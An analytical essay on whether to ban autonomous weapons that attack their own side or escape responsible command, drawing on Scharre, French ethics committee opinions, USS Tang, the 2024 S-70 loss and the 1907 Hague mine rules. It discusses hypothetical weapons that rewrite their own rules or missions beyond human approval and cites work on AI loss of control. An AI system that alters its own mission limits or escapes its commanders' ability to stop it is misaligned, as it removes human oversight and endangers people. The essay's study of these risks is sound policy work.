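# The case for banning fully autonomous weapons that turn on their own side or escape responsible command

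## The weapons in question and how they can fail their own side

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. People set the criteria for its targets, such as a kind of radar signal, but no one chooses the particular radar it attacks. States have argued about these weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and much of that argument concerns civilians, the laws of war and the morality of leaving killing to machines.

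A narrower argument starts from the interests of the armed forces. No army wants a weapon that attacks its own side, ignores its commanders or does something other than what they sent it to do, and governments that disagree widely on the rest of the subject mostly agree that nobody should field one. France has renounced weapons that could escape its chain of command. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that US policy since 2012 has aimed to make "unintended engagements", uses of force that damage people or objects the operators never meant to target, rarer and less harmful. Whether this agreement can support a ban depends on which weapons it covers and on what "turning on its own side" means for a machine.

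### Three types of operation

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts autonomous systems by what a human can do while the machine is working.

In semi-autonomous operation, a machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval, as when a phone drafts a reply and waits for its owner to press "send". Scharre's military example is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radars. Nobody steers it after launch, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view. It is useful only if a crew fires it at a known or likely radar, so each launch amounts to a human approving one attack.

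In supervised operation, the machine carries on unless a human stops it. With cruise control, for example, the car holds its speed while the driver watches the road and can brake. A military example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that shoots at incoming missiles. It selects targets and fires by itself, but its design allows human control.

A machine operates fully autonomously when no human can watch it and step in before the damage is done. A household thermostat operates this way when the family is on holiday and can't check it until they return. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for radars, and it dives into one when it finds it. Its crew knows roughly where enemy radars are likely to be, but not which one the Harpy will hit. They can choose not to launch another, but they may be unable to recall one already in the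 air.

These labels describe a use and not a device. If the absent family can check and adjust the thermostat from a phone, the same thermostat is under supervision for as long as someone looks at it. Nor does a stop button settle the matter. Scharre points out that a steering wheel offers only "the illusion of control" to an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), applies the same reasoning to Phalanx and to Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, and counts both as weapons with the human out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so much poorer than the machine's. That seems the sounder way to classify them. A weapon counts as supervised when a real operator, with the information and the seconds actually available, could stop it, and some weapons that meet the description on paper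 will fail it in a fast engagement. (Terms also vary between writers: the same entry uses "semi-autonomous" for what Scharre calls supervised.)

### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

For Scharre, a weapon is fully autonomous when nobody can intervene in time. French officials define the term differently. The country's Defence Ethics Committee, in the French defence ministry's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), recalls France's position in the 2019 CCW talks that a fully autonomous system can define or alter the framework of its own mission without human validation and uses lethal force without any human control or oversight. Under the committee's own definition, the weapon's programming lets it change its rules of operation, particularly its rules for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and it can compute decisions to act without any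 human commander having assessed the situation. "Framework of use" means the limits commanders set on a mission's targets, area, duration and conditions. Below, "rule-changing weapon" means a weapon that can alter its own rules or mission without human approval, and "fully autonomous" keeps Scharre's sense.

A simple mine shows how much the two senses differ. Once a navy has laid a mine and sailed away, nobody watches it and nobody can stop it from exploding under the wrong ship, so it is fully autonomous in Scharre's sense. It is also about as simple as a weapon can be. Scharre lists mines with toasters as "automatic" devices, which respond in a fixed way when some threshold is crossed, and he stresses that a system's complexity has no bearing on which type of operation it falls under. The French committee describes an underwater mine as one main sensor tied to one main reaction. Its scheme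 does not count the mine as even *partially* autonomous, a class it reserves for weapons that compute decisions inside a framework set by command. The Harpy is an intermediate case. By Scharre's description it is fully autonomous, but it searches for the radars its makers specified and does not change that instruction.

A weapon could also rewrite its own rules of attack while an officer watches the screen with a working off switch. The French position of 2019 does not cover this case, because it condemns only weapons that both change their own rules and operate without supervision, which is a very small class. The committee notes that the official French definitions describe systems that "do not yet exist". It also reports that some experts object that a machine able to modify its own programming is a contradiction in terms, since a human must have programmed that ability.

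Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object to such demanding definitions. They prefer to start from the US Department of Defense's broad definition, which covers every weapon that selects and engages targets without further human input, including supervised weapons and, on their reading, landmines. They argue that a strict definition can help a government claim that it has no autonomous weapons. They cite the British Ministry of Defence, which used to require that an autonomous system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis declared that it had none and wanted none. The ministry has since softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood also object that including self-modification in the definition settles the debate in advance, because no army could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully.

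The French position still has some merit. A commander who launches a Harpy has at least chosen the kind of target, the area and the length of the search. Those choices no longer hold with a weapon that can change its own rules, which is a different problem from being unable to recall it. Even so, the distinction is less clear than the definition suggests. The committee concedes that, in exceptional cases, a weapon that overrides its specifications might give an advantage that commanders would accept, and it concludes that the dividing line must rest on technical and organisational safeguards. Both properties matter to how weapons fail their own side, because a weapon that can change its rules has more ways to fail, and a failure lasts longer if nobody can intervene in time.

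### Five failures

Scharre defines a loss of control as a situation in which an autonomous system no longer behaves as its operator intends, whatever the cause. To avoid this, operators need to be able to predict how the machine will behave where they use it, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it does. The category is broad, so it helps to divide it by what someone would have had to repair.

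One way a weapon can fail its own side is by mistaking friends for enemies. For example, its seeker picks up a friendly radar, classifies it as hostile and attacks. The result is fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The fault lies in sensing, which here includes the software that interprets what the sensor picks up, and it can occur even when the mission is lawful, the link to headquarters works and no enemy interferes. People make this mistake too. On 1 October 2026, during a large drone attack, a crewed Russian fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter over the Voronezh region, reportedly after taking it for a drone, and all three of the helicopter's crew died. The account in The Insider's *Three killed after Russian Su-35 downs Mi-8 helicopter in Voronezh Region* (2026) comes from Russian pro-war Telegram channels, and Ukrainian sources also reported the loss.

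A weapon can also identify every target correctly but keep operating after its task should have ended. Suppose two armies agree to a ceasefire at noon, and ten minutes later a loitering munition that is out of radio contact destroys an enemy radar. The munition found what its crew sent it to find, but it did not stop when it should have, because no time limit expired, no recall signal got through, or nobody had built in either. Such a weapon can do harm even without firing. Scharre, crediting the point to the arms-control researcher John Borrie, compares an armed machine that has stopped responding to commands to a "mad guard dog". He notes that its presence would complicate operations as a minefield does, but over a much wider area. Its owners would have to keep their troops away until it ran out of fuel or ammunition.

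Capture or deception by an enemy is a fault in security. Scharre distinguishes hacking, which exploits weaknesses in the software, from spoofing, which feeds the weapon false data, and from what he calls behavioural hacking, in which an opponent exploits a machine's known habits without touching its software. This failure can look just like mistaken identity. In July 2026 Ukrainian sources claimed that intruders in a Russian military network had led Russian air defences to shoot down a Russian Su-57 fighter. Nobody has verified the claim, which Udinmwen (2026) calls extraordinary in *Russian $50m Su-57 crash sparks extraordinary Ukrainian claim*. If the claim were true, the wreckage would look like that of an ordinary friendly-fire accident, but the network would have needed repair, and a better sensor might not have prevented the loss.

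A weapon can also fail its own side by obeying someone who has no right to give it orders. For example, a colonel who joins a coup could use his own valid codes to send the army's drones against the presidential guard, without hacking the drones or deceiving their sensors. The fault lies in authority, meaning the weapon's connection to responsible command, the lawful human chain that gives orders and answers for the results. Under the French committee's guidelines, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it, and one weapon must not be able to give another a mission that departs from the original framework unless the chain of command has approved it first. The second guideline matters because the unauthorised orders could come from another machine. Encryption that keeps out foreign hackers does not stop a disloyal officer who holds the keys, so this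 failure needs to be distinguished from enemy capture, even though the wrong people direct the weapon in both cases.

Last, a weapon can pursue a goal in ways its commanders did not authorise. Scharre describes a fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, before any shooting has begun. It detects an enemy radar, which is a legitimate type of target, and destroys it. The sensor had identified the target correctly, the mission was still under way, no enemy had tampered with the drone and a lawful commander had sent it. But the commander wanted only a patrol, and the drone fired the first shot of a war. The fault lies in the gap between the software's goal ("destroy enemy radars") and the commander's ("destroy enemy radars if we are at war"). An ordinary fixed program can contain this gap from the start, and a rule-changing weapon could also create it during the mission by altering limits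 that its commanders had set correctly.

These five divisions resemble what a more general theory of control would predict. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires three things: a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention; enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs the system; and subsystems whose goals fit those of the whole. If a force is the whole and its weapon a subsystem, mistaken identity is a failure of sensing, and a weapon that runs on is one that its commanders' interventions no longer reach. Enemy deception is a disturbance too strong for the defences, and the drone that starts a war has a goal that does not fit the force's. The paper also argues that control is always relative to somebody, which accounts for the division concerning authority,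 since the colonel can have excellent control of drones that the government has lost control of.

Real accidents will often involve more than one of these faults. A spoofed weapon that misidentifies a friendly ship and cannot be recalled has both a security fault and a stopping fault, and an investigator should report both.

### USS Tang, 1944

The clearest case of a weapon turning on those who fired it is that of the American submarine USS Tang, and it involved no computer. On the night of 24 October 1944, during her fifth war patrol, Tang was in the Formosa Strait and returned on the surface to finish off a Japanese transport she had already stopped. She had two torpedoes left, both of which her crew had rechecked. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang I (SS-306)*, she fired the first from 900 yards and it ran straight. The second broke the surface, curved left and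 circled back, striking the submarine near the stern about 20 seconds after it was fired.

The captain, Richard O'Kane, survived, and the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)* follows his report. He called for emergency speed and the crew threw the rudder over, but this only shifted the hit from the middle of the ship to the stern. Nine men survived and became prisoners of war. USSVI, an organisation of submarine veterans, counts 78 dead and dates the loss to 25 October. Until then, 22 of the patrol's 24 torpedoes had hit enemy ships and one had missed.

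A gyroscope steered torpedoes of the period. After launch, it turned the torpedo to the bearing the crew had set, then straightened its course. In a circular run, the torpedo kept turning. The popular history site Amusing Planet (2019) reports at least thirty documented circular runs by torpedoes from American submarines in the Second World War, two of them fatal. Circular runs were therefore a known failure, and Tang's careful crew could not rule one out by inspection.

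The torpedo case fits only one entry on the list, a failure to stop, and only if "task" is read narrowly, because the turn should have ended and nobody aboard could end it. Mistaken identity does not apply, since the crew chose the target and the mechanism only steered, which also means the torpedo was not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. Enemy interference, unlawful orders and misdirected goals do not apply either. One could reasonably object that this was a mechanical breakdown of the steering and that the list needs a sixth entry for broken parts. But a broken part endangers the owner through its effect on the weapon's behaviour, and here the effect was a turn that continued past its proper end with no way to call it off. The obvious remedies, such as a device that disarms a torpedo once it has turned too far, address that failure to stop.

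The case also shows what "no human can intervene in time" means in practice. O'Kane saw the failure at once, understood it and gave the right orders, but he had about 20 seconds and could control only his own ship.

### The S-70, 2024

The S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is a Russian stealth combat drone that is the size of a fighter jet and weighs more than 20 tonnes. On 5 October 2024, one came down in Ukrainian-held territory near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Video showed two vapour trails converging and a flash. According to the reconstruction in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, the drone went astray, and a Russian Su-57 fighter that had been flying with it chased it and apparently shot it down to keep Ukraine from capturing it.

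Black, Kennedy and Lucas (2024) write in *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* that Russia shot down its Okhotnik drone after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory. Khomenko reports in *British Intelligence Labels Downing of Russia's "Okhotnik" Drone a Costly Military Blunder* that the British Ministry of Defence also concluded that Russia had lost control of the drone and destroyed it to prevent its capture.

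The reason control failed is much less certain. Analysts consulted by the BBC thought Ukrainian jamming was a possible cause. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, reports that unnamed Russian officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the accompanying aircraft had shot it down for safety reasons. Jennings cautions that the wreckage included munitions, which points to a combat mission, and that the video does not establish that the other aircraft was a Su-57. DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 "Okhotnik" Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024), published on the day of the incident, carried two other accounts, one that a Ukrainian fighter had fired the missile and one that a data link had been faulty. Moscow had made no official comment when the BBC and Jennings wrote. The public evidence consists largely of a video, photographs of debris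 and anonymous remarks.

The type of failure therefore depends on what cut the drone off from its operators. If it was a malfunction, the failure was one of stopping, because the drone flew on, armed, and nobody could turn it round. If it was Ukrainian jamming, the drone failed in security as well as in stopping, although jamming that only cuts a link falls short of capture or deception. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the S-70 fired on Russian forces or chose a target by itself. It is also unclear how autonomous the drone was. Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine* notes that a defence ministry official, Aleksey Krivoruchko, had promised artificial intelligence and autonomous attack functions, but a Ukrainian aviation expert told the BBC that the wreck might still have to be examined to learn whether the drone could find targets with its own radar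 or only carried weapons programmed with coordinates.

Russia most likely attacked its own S-70 deliberately, so it would be wrong to cite the drone as a robot that rebelled. The case does show that losing control of a weapon can seriously harm an armed force even if the weapon never fires. Russia is thought to have built four prototypes. It lost one of them, perhaps the most advanced, and Ukrainian engineers got to examine the remains. Another aircraft was close enough to act. A drone of this kind has a reported range of 6,000 kilometres, and without an escort its damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before someone corrected or stopped it, would have been quite different.

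### Whether the weapon needs intelligence or intent

A weapon needs neither intelligence nor intent to "turn on" its own side in the way armed forces fear, though the phrase ordinarily means betrayal and suggests a machine with motives. The torpedo that sank Tang was guided by a gyroscope and had no capacity to represent its operators, yet it killed 78 of them.

The definitions also do not depend on a weapon having intentions of its own. Scharre defines a loss of control by whether the machine's behaviour matches the human operator's intentions. When he warns of large numbers of weapons turning on friendly forces, the causes he lists are hacking, manipulation by an enemy, unexpected interactions with the environment, malfunctions and software errors, none of which requires the weapon to have a motive. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control through disruption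 alone, without any machine gaining it. In their view, AI far below the level of superintelligence (a system that far surpasses human abilities) can cause this, and the potential for it has existed for a long time. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. They add that a weapon built to select and attack targets should still count as an autonomous weapon while it is malfunctioning, since otherwise a rule about such weapons would lapse just when one failed.

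The French committee warns against using human-like words for weapons for a related reason. A weapon's autonomy is automation carried out by software, and people wrote the software's rules, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others. Calling a drone "disobedient" draws attention away from whoever gave it no recall signal.

A weapon's sophistication still matters. A gyroscope can fail in a handful of ways, which engineers can list. Scharre worries that complex software may behave well under most conditions while nobody can verify how it will behave under all of them, so operators know less about its limits. The failure of goals also becomes a greater risk as capability grows, because a more capable machine can reach its goal in more ways that nobody approved. At the extreme, *Warfare* describes a hypothetical system with something like moral agency, in "a loop of its own".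 Such a system might have the intent that the word "betray" implies, but the military case against unreliable weapons does not depend on one existing.

The scope of a ban is therefore hard to set. A ban that required intent to harm the weapon's own side would have covered neither Tang's torpedo nor the S-70, while a ban on every weapon capable of such harm would have outlawed the torpedo and most of what armies have ever carried.

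## Why armed forces reject weapons they cannot control

One way to settle the ban's scope would be to cover only weapons that armies would refuse anyway, which we could try to identify by their military usefulness. A weapon is useful to commanders only so far as it serves their purpose, such as disabling a radar or holding a bridge. A weapon that may attack its own side or ignore orders does not do this reliably, so no competent force wants one. A government that agrees to ban such weapons therefore gives up nothing.

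In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) argues that a weapon that can change its own rules would be unpredictable and so "militarily useless". He was a member of the French Defence Ethics Committee but was writing in his own name.

People who disagree about nearly everything else to do with autonomous weapons can accept this argument. A government may believe that machines will one day spare more civilians than soldiers do, and still not want a machine that shells the government's own troops. Two steps in the argument are doubtful: that armed forces will not want a weapon if it is unreliable, and that states give up nothing by banning a weapon their forces do not want.

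### What governments have said

At a CCW session in Geneva in November 2017, Japan asked whether a commander would ever be reluctant to deploy an autonomous weapon. Alan Brown, a lieutenant colonel from the British Ministry of Defence, replied that soldiers would never want to use unpredictable equipment, partly for moral reasons and partly because a system they know to be reliable has tactical value. *Losing control* (Acheson, 2017), written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, summarises the exchange. On the same panel, the French brigadier Patrick Bezombes described fully autonomous weapons as outside the military hierarchy, beyond control and impossible to deactivate.

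British, French and US policy statements also call for a human role in the use of weapons. Jeangène Vilmer quotes Britain's position that its weapons "will always be under human oversight and control". Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said in May 2021 that France would not entrust life and death to a machine that "would escape any human control". The 2012 US directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Jeangène Vilmer treats these as one position and counts human control among the few points of consensus in the UN debate.

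The American wording is weaker than he suggests. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, and the directive regulates how the Pentagon builds and uses autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

In 2017, Russia's delegation instead asked whether the real worry was autonomy or features such as unpredictability and loss of human control, which in its view other high-tech weapons share. It also questioned why supporters of a prohibition were being "selective". A government that does not want uncontrollable weapons could take this position, but taking it does not commit a government to refusing them. Acheson records only questions from China, one about how automation differs from AI and another about what might be learned from self-driving cars.

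The clear statements thus come from three allies, and they are easy to make. No government would say it wanted a weapon that ignores orders, so these statements do not show whether a government would accept one under pressure.

Sierra Leone's delegation raised a related doubt at the same session. It noted that speakers at earlier meetings had said the technology was far off and that no commander would delegate command to it, but speakers were now describing its cost-effectiveness and military advantages. The delegation asked whether there were situations in which a commander would use it. Acheson's summary includes no reply.

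### Drifting mines and spent torpedoes, 1907

What states have given up is better evidence than their statements. The older of two common precedents is Hague Convention VIII of 1907, on contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article I, as published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless these become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they have missed their mark.

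The convention's stated aim, in its preamble, was to secure peaceful navigation despite the existence of war, although all three rules concern a weapon its user no longer controls and so resemble an early ban on uncontrollable weapons. An introductory note on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, traces the rules to the use of mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the wish to protect neutral commerce. A question in the British parliament also cited casualties and danger to neutral shipping from mines adrift on the high seas during and after that war (Hansard, 1907). Britain later proposed abolishing floating mines because of the harm to innocent third parties. The conference rejected the idea, according to *Floating Mines*, an article of the period in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive.

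Some delegations may have opposed unanchored mines because they feared for their own ships. The Spectator (1907) noted that Russia and Japan, which had recently been at war with each other, both wanted to prohibit these mines entirely. Their crews had sailed among loose mines, but so had neutral merchants, and the magazine gives no motive for either country's position.

According to a 1914 newspaper in Papers Past, a German admiral at the conference disagreed. He argued that a squadron fleeing a fleet might have to drop unanchored mines to hold off its pursuers, and that a one-hour limit would make the mines worthless. Nobody could steer or recall such mines, but his request made military sense because the squadron would be steaming away from them. They would endanger the pursuers and anyone who passed later.

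On 10 August 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Japanese destroyers crossed ahead of the Russian battle line, and an eyewitness reported two drifting mines. The Russian admiral signalled a warning and turned his whole fleet by 45 degrees. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925) notes that nobody knows whether the destroyers had laid any mines, but considers the question unimportant because fear of mines had forced the turn. A weapon beyond anyone's control can evidently be useful, as long as its user is out of range when it goes astray.

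The torpedo rule comes closest to self-protection, since a torpedo that stays live may circle back. But a torpedo that disarms itself only at the end of its run would arguably comply, and it could still have sunk USS Tang 20 seconds after launch. The danger to a state's own forces therefore explains little of the 1907 convention. States accepted limits mainly to protect neutral shipping, and they rejected a full ban, which would have been easy to accept if they had generally thought such mines useless.

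### Biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare for the United States, saying that it has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics. According to the printed White House statement in the Harvard-hosted Meselson Archive, the decision followed more than six months of work by the State and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies and others on the first such review in over 15 years. The statement describes the existing programmes as lacking definition and direction.

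The danger to its own side explains much of why the United States renounced biological weapons. An army cannot recall an infection, and a global epidemic would reach the country that started it. In the same announcement, Nixon promised only that the United States would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, which left it free to retaliate with them. Chemical weapons are easier to control because a gas cloud disperses, while a contagious disease can spread from person to person for months.

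Even so, the decision was easy for America because its nuclear arsenal could deter a biological attack without biological weapons. The comparison with autonomous weapons is also loose. An autonomous weapon could endanger its own side by misidentifying a target, failing to follow an order or failing to stop, and only the last of these resembles an epidemic.

The Soviet Union did not share the American judgement. Both countries had competent armed forces and the same biology to consider, but the Soviet government decided that the weapon was worth the danger. It joined the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons and then expanded a secret programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

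### Why a force might accept the risk

Armed forces have never required their weapons to be perfectly reliable. The US Navy knew that its torpedoes sometimes ran in circles, but it kept firing them because most ran straight.

Let p be the chance that a weapon harms its own side, L the loss if it does, G the gain if it works, and A the value of the best alternative. Using the weapon is the better choice, on average, if (1 − p)G − pL is greater than A, or equivalently if p is less than (G − A)/(G + L). If the gain is 1, the loss is 10 and the alternative is to do nothing, worth 0, the commander should accept a risk of up to 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If doing nothing instead means losing a position worth 5, the alternative is worth −5. The acceptable risk then rises to 6 in 11, about 55 per cent, only because the alternative is worse.

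The figures are invented, and no staff officer works this way in a battle. But the example shows why armed forces might still want an unreliable weapon, and how different pressures affect the decision.

An enemy who jams the radio link makes a remotely piloted drone nearly worthless. The natural remedy is a drone that needs no link, but without a link its operators cannot recall it. Jeangène Vilmer lists safeguards that should come with partially autonomous weapons, including emergency deactivation or self-destruction when communication fails. An army that expects heavy jamming has a reason to leave that safeguard out, because it would let the enemy get rid of the drones by jamming them.

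Speed has a similar effect. Jeangène Vilmer expects defence against hypersonic weapons, which fly at at least five times the speed of sound, to require greater autonomy. At five times the speed of sound, a missile that radar detects 100 kilometres away arrives in about a minute. At twenty times, the highest speed he mentions, it arrives in roughly 15 seconds, less time than the captain of Tang had. A navy facing such missiles may prefer a defence that nobody can stop in time to one that fires too late.

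Fear of falling behind affects even governments that have renounced the weapons. The French defence ministry's ethics committee wants France to refuse to use, make or export rule-changing weapons, but to continue research so that it can keep up scientifically and counter them. The committee calls their use by an enemy state or terrorist group "likely", which weakens the claim that nobody wants them. At the 2017 session, Uganda and Pakistan were already worried about an arms race.

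The German admiral's case was one of desperation, and his government allowed for it. According to The Spectator, Baron Marschall, the chief German delegate in 1907, said that Germany would never resort to such mines except in "imperative necessity". That exception would release Germany from its promise when it was most tempted to use them.

The last motive is indifference to one's own troops. The people who choose a weapon are often not the ones near it, and if they care less about the troops who are, L falls. If a commander counts the loss as 2 instead of 10, and doing nothing is again worth 0, the acceptable risk rises from 9 to 33 per cent. The French committee sees no reason to assume that terrorist groups, or certain countries that do not share French values, will refrain from seeking these weapons, whatever the effects on their targets, civilians or, in some circumstances, their own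 soldiers.

Defenders of the premise have two good answers. The first is that the arithmetic works only if a commander can estimate the risk, p, and Brown was talking about unpredictable equipment. This objection is serious for novel and complex weapons, but weaker in an emergency, when a commander who would accept any risk below 55 per cent needs only a rough guess. The second is that the argument is only about *competent* forces. But the German admiral was not incompetent, and if accepting the risk is itself a sign of incompetence, the premise becomes true by definition and cannot help predict what governments will do.

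Jamming and speed give an army reason to want a weapon that it cannot recall or stop in time, and such weapons, including the Harpy, already exist. But jamming and speed give it little reason to want a weapon that picks its own mission, because it can set fixed limits on targets, area and time before launch, and those limits will hold without a radio.

The committee does concede that overriding a weapon's specifications might sometimes bring an advantage. It gives no example, but one could arise if commanders confined a munition to one valley until six o'clock and its target, a missile launcher, drove out over the ridge at five to six. A munition able to extend its own search area would catch the launcher. In urgent situations, the committee would require the weapon to alert the chain of command, which must explicitly approve any new framework of use. That works if the munition has a communications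 link and the officers have time to reply. Jamming may cut the link, and at very high speed there may be no time for a reply. The army must then either lose the target or let the munition change its own limits.

The premise that nobody wants such weapons combines two claims. The first, that nobody wants a weapon to turn on its own side or escape responsible command, is close to a truism. The second is that nobody wants a weapon that might do so, but armed forces have wanted such weapons in some wars. The premise holds up best for rule-changing weapons, whose advantage is speculative and whose risk is hard to estimate.

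### Whether a ban on unwanted weapons is idle

Supporters of a ban therefore face a dilemma: either no government would build these weapons and a ban is unnecessary, or some would, and the agreement against them includes governments that would abandon it under pressure. Jeangène Vilmer raises a version of this problem with his own committee's definition, which is so narrow that France may be renouncing something nobody ever wanted. He calls the concern legitimate and replies that the committee was trying to add intellectual rigour. He also says that states agree they do not want the weapons but disagree about whether to ban them in advance.

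The dilemma is less tight than it sounds, because a government's decision can depend on what its rival does.

| How a government values the weapon | If its rival holds back | If its rival builds | What a ban can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth having in any case | Hold back | Hold back | Very little |
| Worth having only against a rival that has it | Hold back | Build | Prevent a race by reassuring both sides |
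| Worth having in any case | Build | Build | Nothing without inspection and penalties |

Taken literally, the usefulness argument implies that every government belongs in the top row, where a ban would indeed change nothing. The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma if both sides would be better off with neither building the weapon. The middle row is what game theorists call an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable there, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. A government in that row can truthfully say it does not want the weapon and still build it because it fears the other side will.

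Governments have acted in all three ways. Nixon gave up biological weapons regardless of what other countries did, but his chemical policy was conditional because it ruled out only first use. The Soviet germ programme belongs in the bottom row. France's declared policy belongs in the top row, since the committee wants the means to neutralise an enemy's rule-changing weapons "without using LAWS ourselves" (lethal autonomous weapon systems).

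The case for a ban as a way to restrain arms races therefore depends on how many governments are in the middle row. Probably a good many are, given the fears of falling behind, but this is not clear from their public statements. The Hague convention shows how fragile conditional restraint can be. Under Article VII, its rules apply only if every belligerent in a war is a party, so a single belligerent that is not a party releases all the others. A newspaper in Papers Past reported that when war came in 1914, the international lawyer Pearce Higgins warned that Germany might plead that it was not bound at all, although it had ratified the convention. The convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907.

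A second reply is that a ban binds future governments. Preferences about weapons change, as Sierra Leone noted, and a government in peacetime can easily give up a weapon that its successor will badly want in a losing war. This is the best answer to the charge that a ban is pointless because armed forces already reject these weapons, since they may want them in ten years. A ban works best if states agree to it before anyone has the weapon, when no service relies on it and no company earns money from it.

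The Hague convention was initially to run for seven years, after which a state could leave with six months' notice. That is short notice, but a formal withdrawal is public, so rivals get a warning. A promise like Nixon's can lapse more quietly until a treaty reinforces it.

A ban can also settle expectations among people who never attend a conference, such as weapons designers, procurement officials and export licensers. Brown disagreed. He thought national weapons reviews, in which each government checks a new weapon against the laws of war, were the best way to assess these systems and would keep unacceptable ones out of service. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross answered that reviews are necessary but may reach different results in different countries, so that some states press ahead with few limits while others hold back. Her point applies especially to unpredictability,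 since armies have no common standard for how much is too much. The Hague convention also gives her some support, because despite its defects it influenced the customary law on sea mines, the rules that bind states through settled practice.

None of these replies shows that governments would lose nothing under a ban. Those in the top row would give up little, though a loosely worded ban could also cover weapons they want. Those in the middle row would give up a form of insurance and would reasonably ask what they get in return. Self-interest also gives an army every reason to fix a weapon that endangers its own troops, but much less reason to fix one that strays over another country's territory. That is why the delegates of 1907 were writing rules to protect neutral ships.

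Reassurance also depends on what each side can see of the other's work. France intends to study rule-changing weapons to defeat them, but much of what its engineers learn would also help them build one. A rival watching from outside has only France's word that this is the purpose. A ban on use would not remove that doubt, and a ban on development would need inspectors who could tell research meant to defeat these weapons from research meant to build them.

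## Responsible command

Suppose the munition in the valley extends its own search area and destroys the missile launcher beyond the ridge. The mission is a military success. According to a second argument, it still goes wrong when the munition crosses the ridge, because nobody with the authority to approve the use of force there has done so.

The argument from responsible command is that lawful force requires orders from an authority that can direct it, stop it and answer for it, and that a weapon that sets or changes its own mission uses force that no such authority ordered. Armed forces should therefore not use such a weapon, even if it performs well. The argument from usefulness cannot establish this, because an army that is losing a war may find an uncontrollable weapon worth the risk.

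The first premise has a firm basis in law. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a state's armed forces as organised forces under a command responsible to the state for the conduct of its subordinates. But that definition is about people. With a rifle, what matters legally is what soldiers and their officers do with it. The argument extends to a weapon only if the weapon takes over something officers normally decide, such as where to fight and against what. A rule-changing weapon meets this condition, unlike a torpedo running in a circle, although nobody can direct or stop the torpedo either.

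### What a chain of command does

A commander assesses the situation, gives an order, receives reports and, if necessary, changes or cancels the mission. The French defence ministry's ethics committee describes assessment as weighing every factor affecting the military situation to decide what to do. The committee considers assessment and reporting the command's two essential duties and wants safeguards to stop officers handing them over to a machine. The order sets the framework of use, and no weapon should operate without one. Afterwards the command must evaluate the consequences of lethal actions, and only the command may change a mission's targets or cancel the mission.

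Different weapons interrupt this work at different points. The table compares two weapons: a loitering munition that has fixed limits but has lost its radio link, and a weapon that changes its rules but whose operator still has a working link and an off switch.

| Task of command | Fixed limits, no radio link | Can change its limits, working link |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Complete before launch, then goes out of date | Complete before launch, but for a mission the weapon may abandon |
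| Order | Still describes what the weapon may attack | May no longer describe it |
| Receive reports | Not possible | Possible |
| Cancel | Not possible | Possible, if the operator notices the change in time |

The French joint doctrine centre's definitions, reprinted by the French defence ministry, allow a weapon to complete its mission without a communications link, provided that it complies strictly with the last framework it received. Commanders may therefore be temporarily unable to receive reports or cancel the mission. Lawand, of the Red Cross, took a stricter view. Acheson reports that she thought compliance with the laws of war may require constant supervision and a link through which an operator can adjust or cancel the mission.

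The French view fits better with how armed forces have long worked. A submarine captain out of radio contact follows his last orders and is still considered part of the chain of command. But unlike the captain, a munition that merely follows its limits cannot reassess the situation, so its limits need to be tighter than his.

The doctrine centre goes too far in the other direction when it defines a fully autonomous system as one with "no relationship of subordination with the chain of command" and concludes that nobody can control or deactivate it. This does not follow, because the weapon in the right-hand column has departed from its order and its operator can still switch it off. He can end the weapon's new mission, but he did not choose it, and he learns what it is by watching.

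### France's reasons for renouncing rule-changing weapons

The French defence ministry's committee supports the government's renunciation because rule-changing weapons would break the chain of command, contradict a principle of the French constitution, offer no assurance of complying with humanitarian law (the laws of war) and violate French military ethics.

The committee derives the constitutional principle of "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces" from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21. Under this principle, military leaders answer for the use of force and are subject to the authority of the president and the government. A weapon that could choose its own missions would take some decisions about the use of force away from people whom voters can remove.

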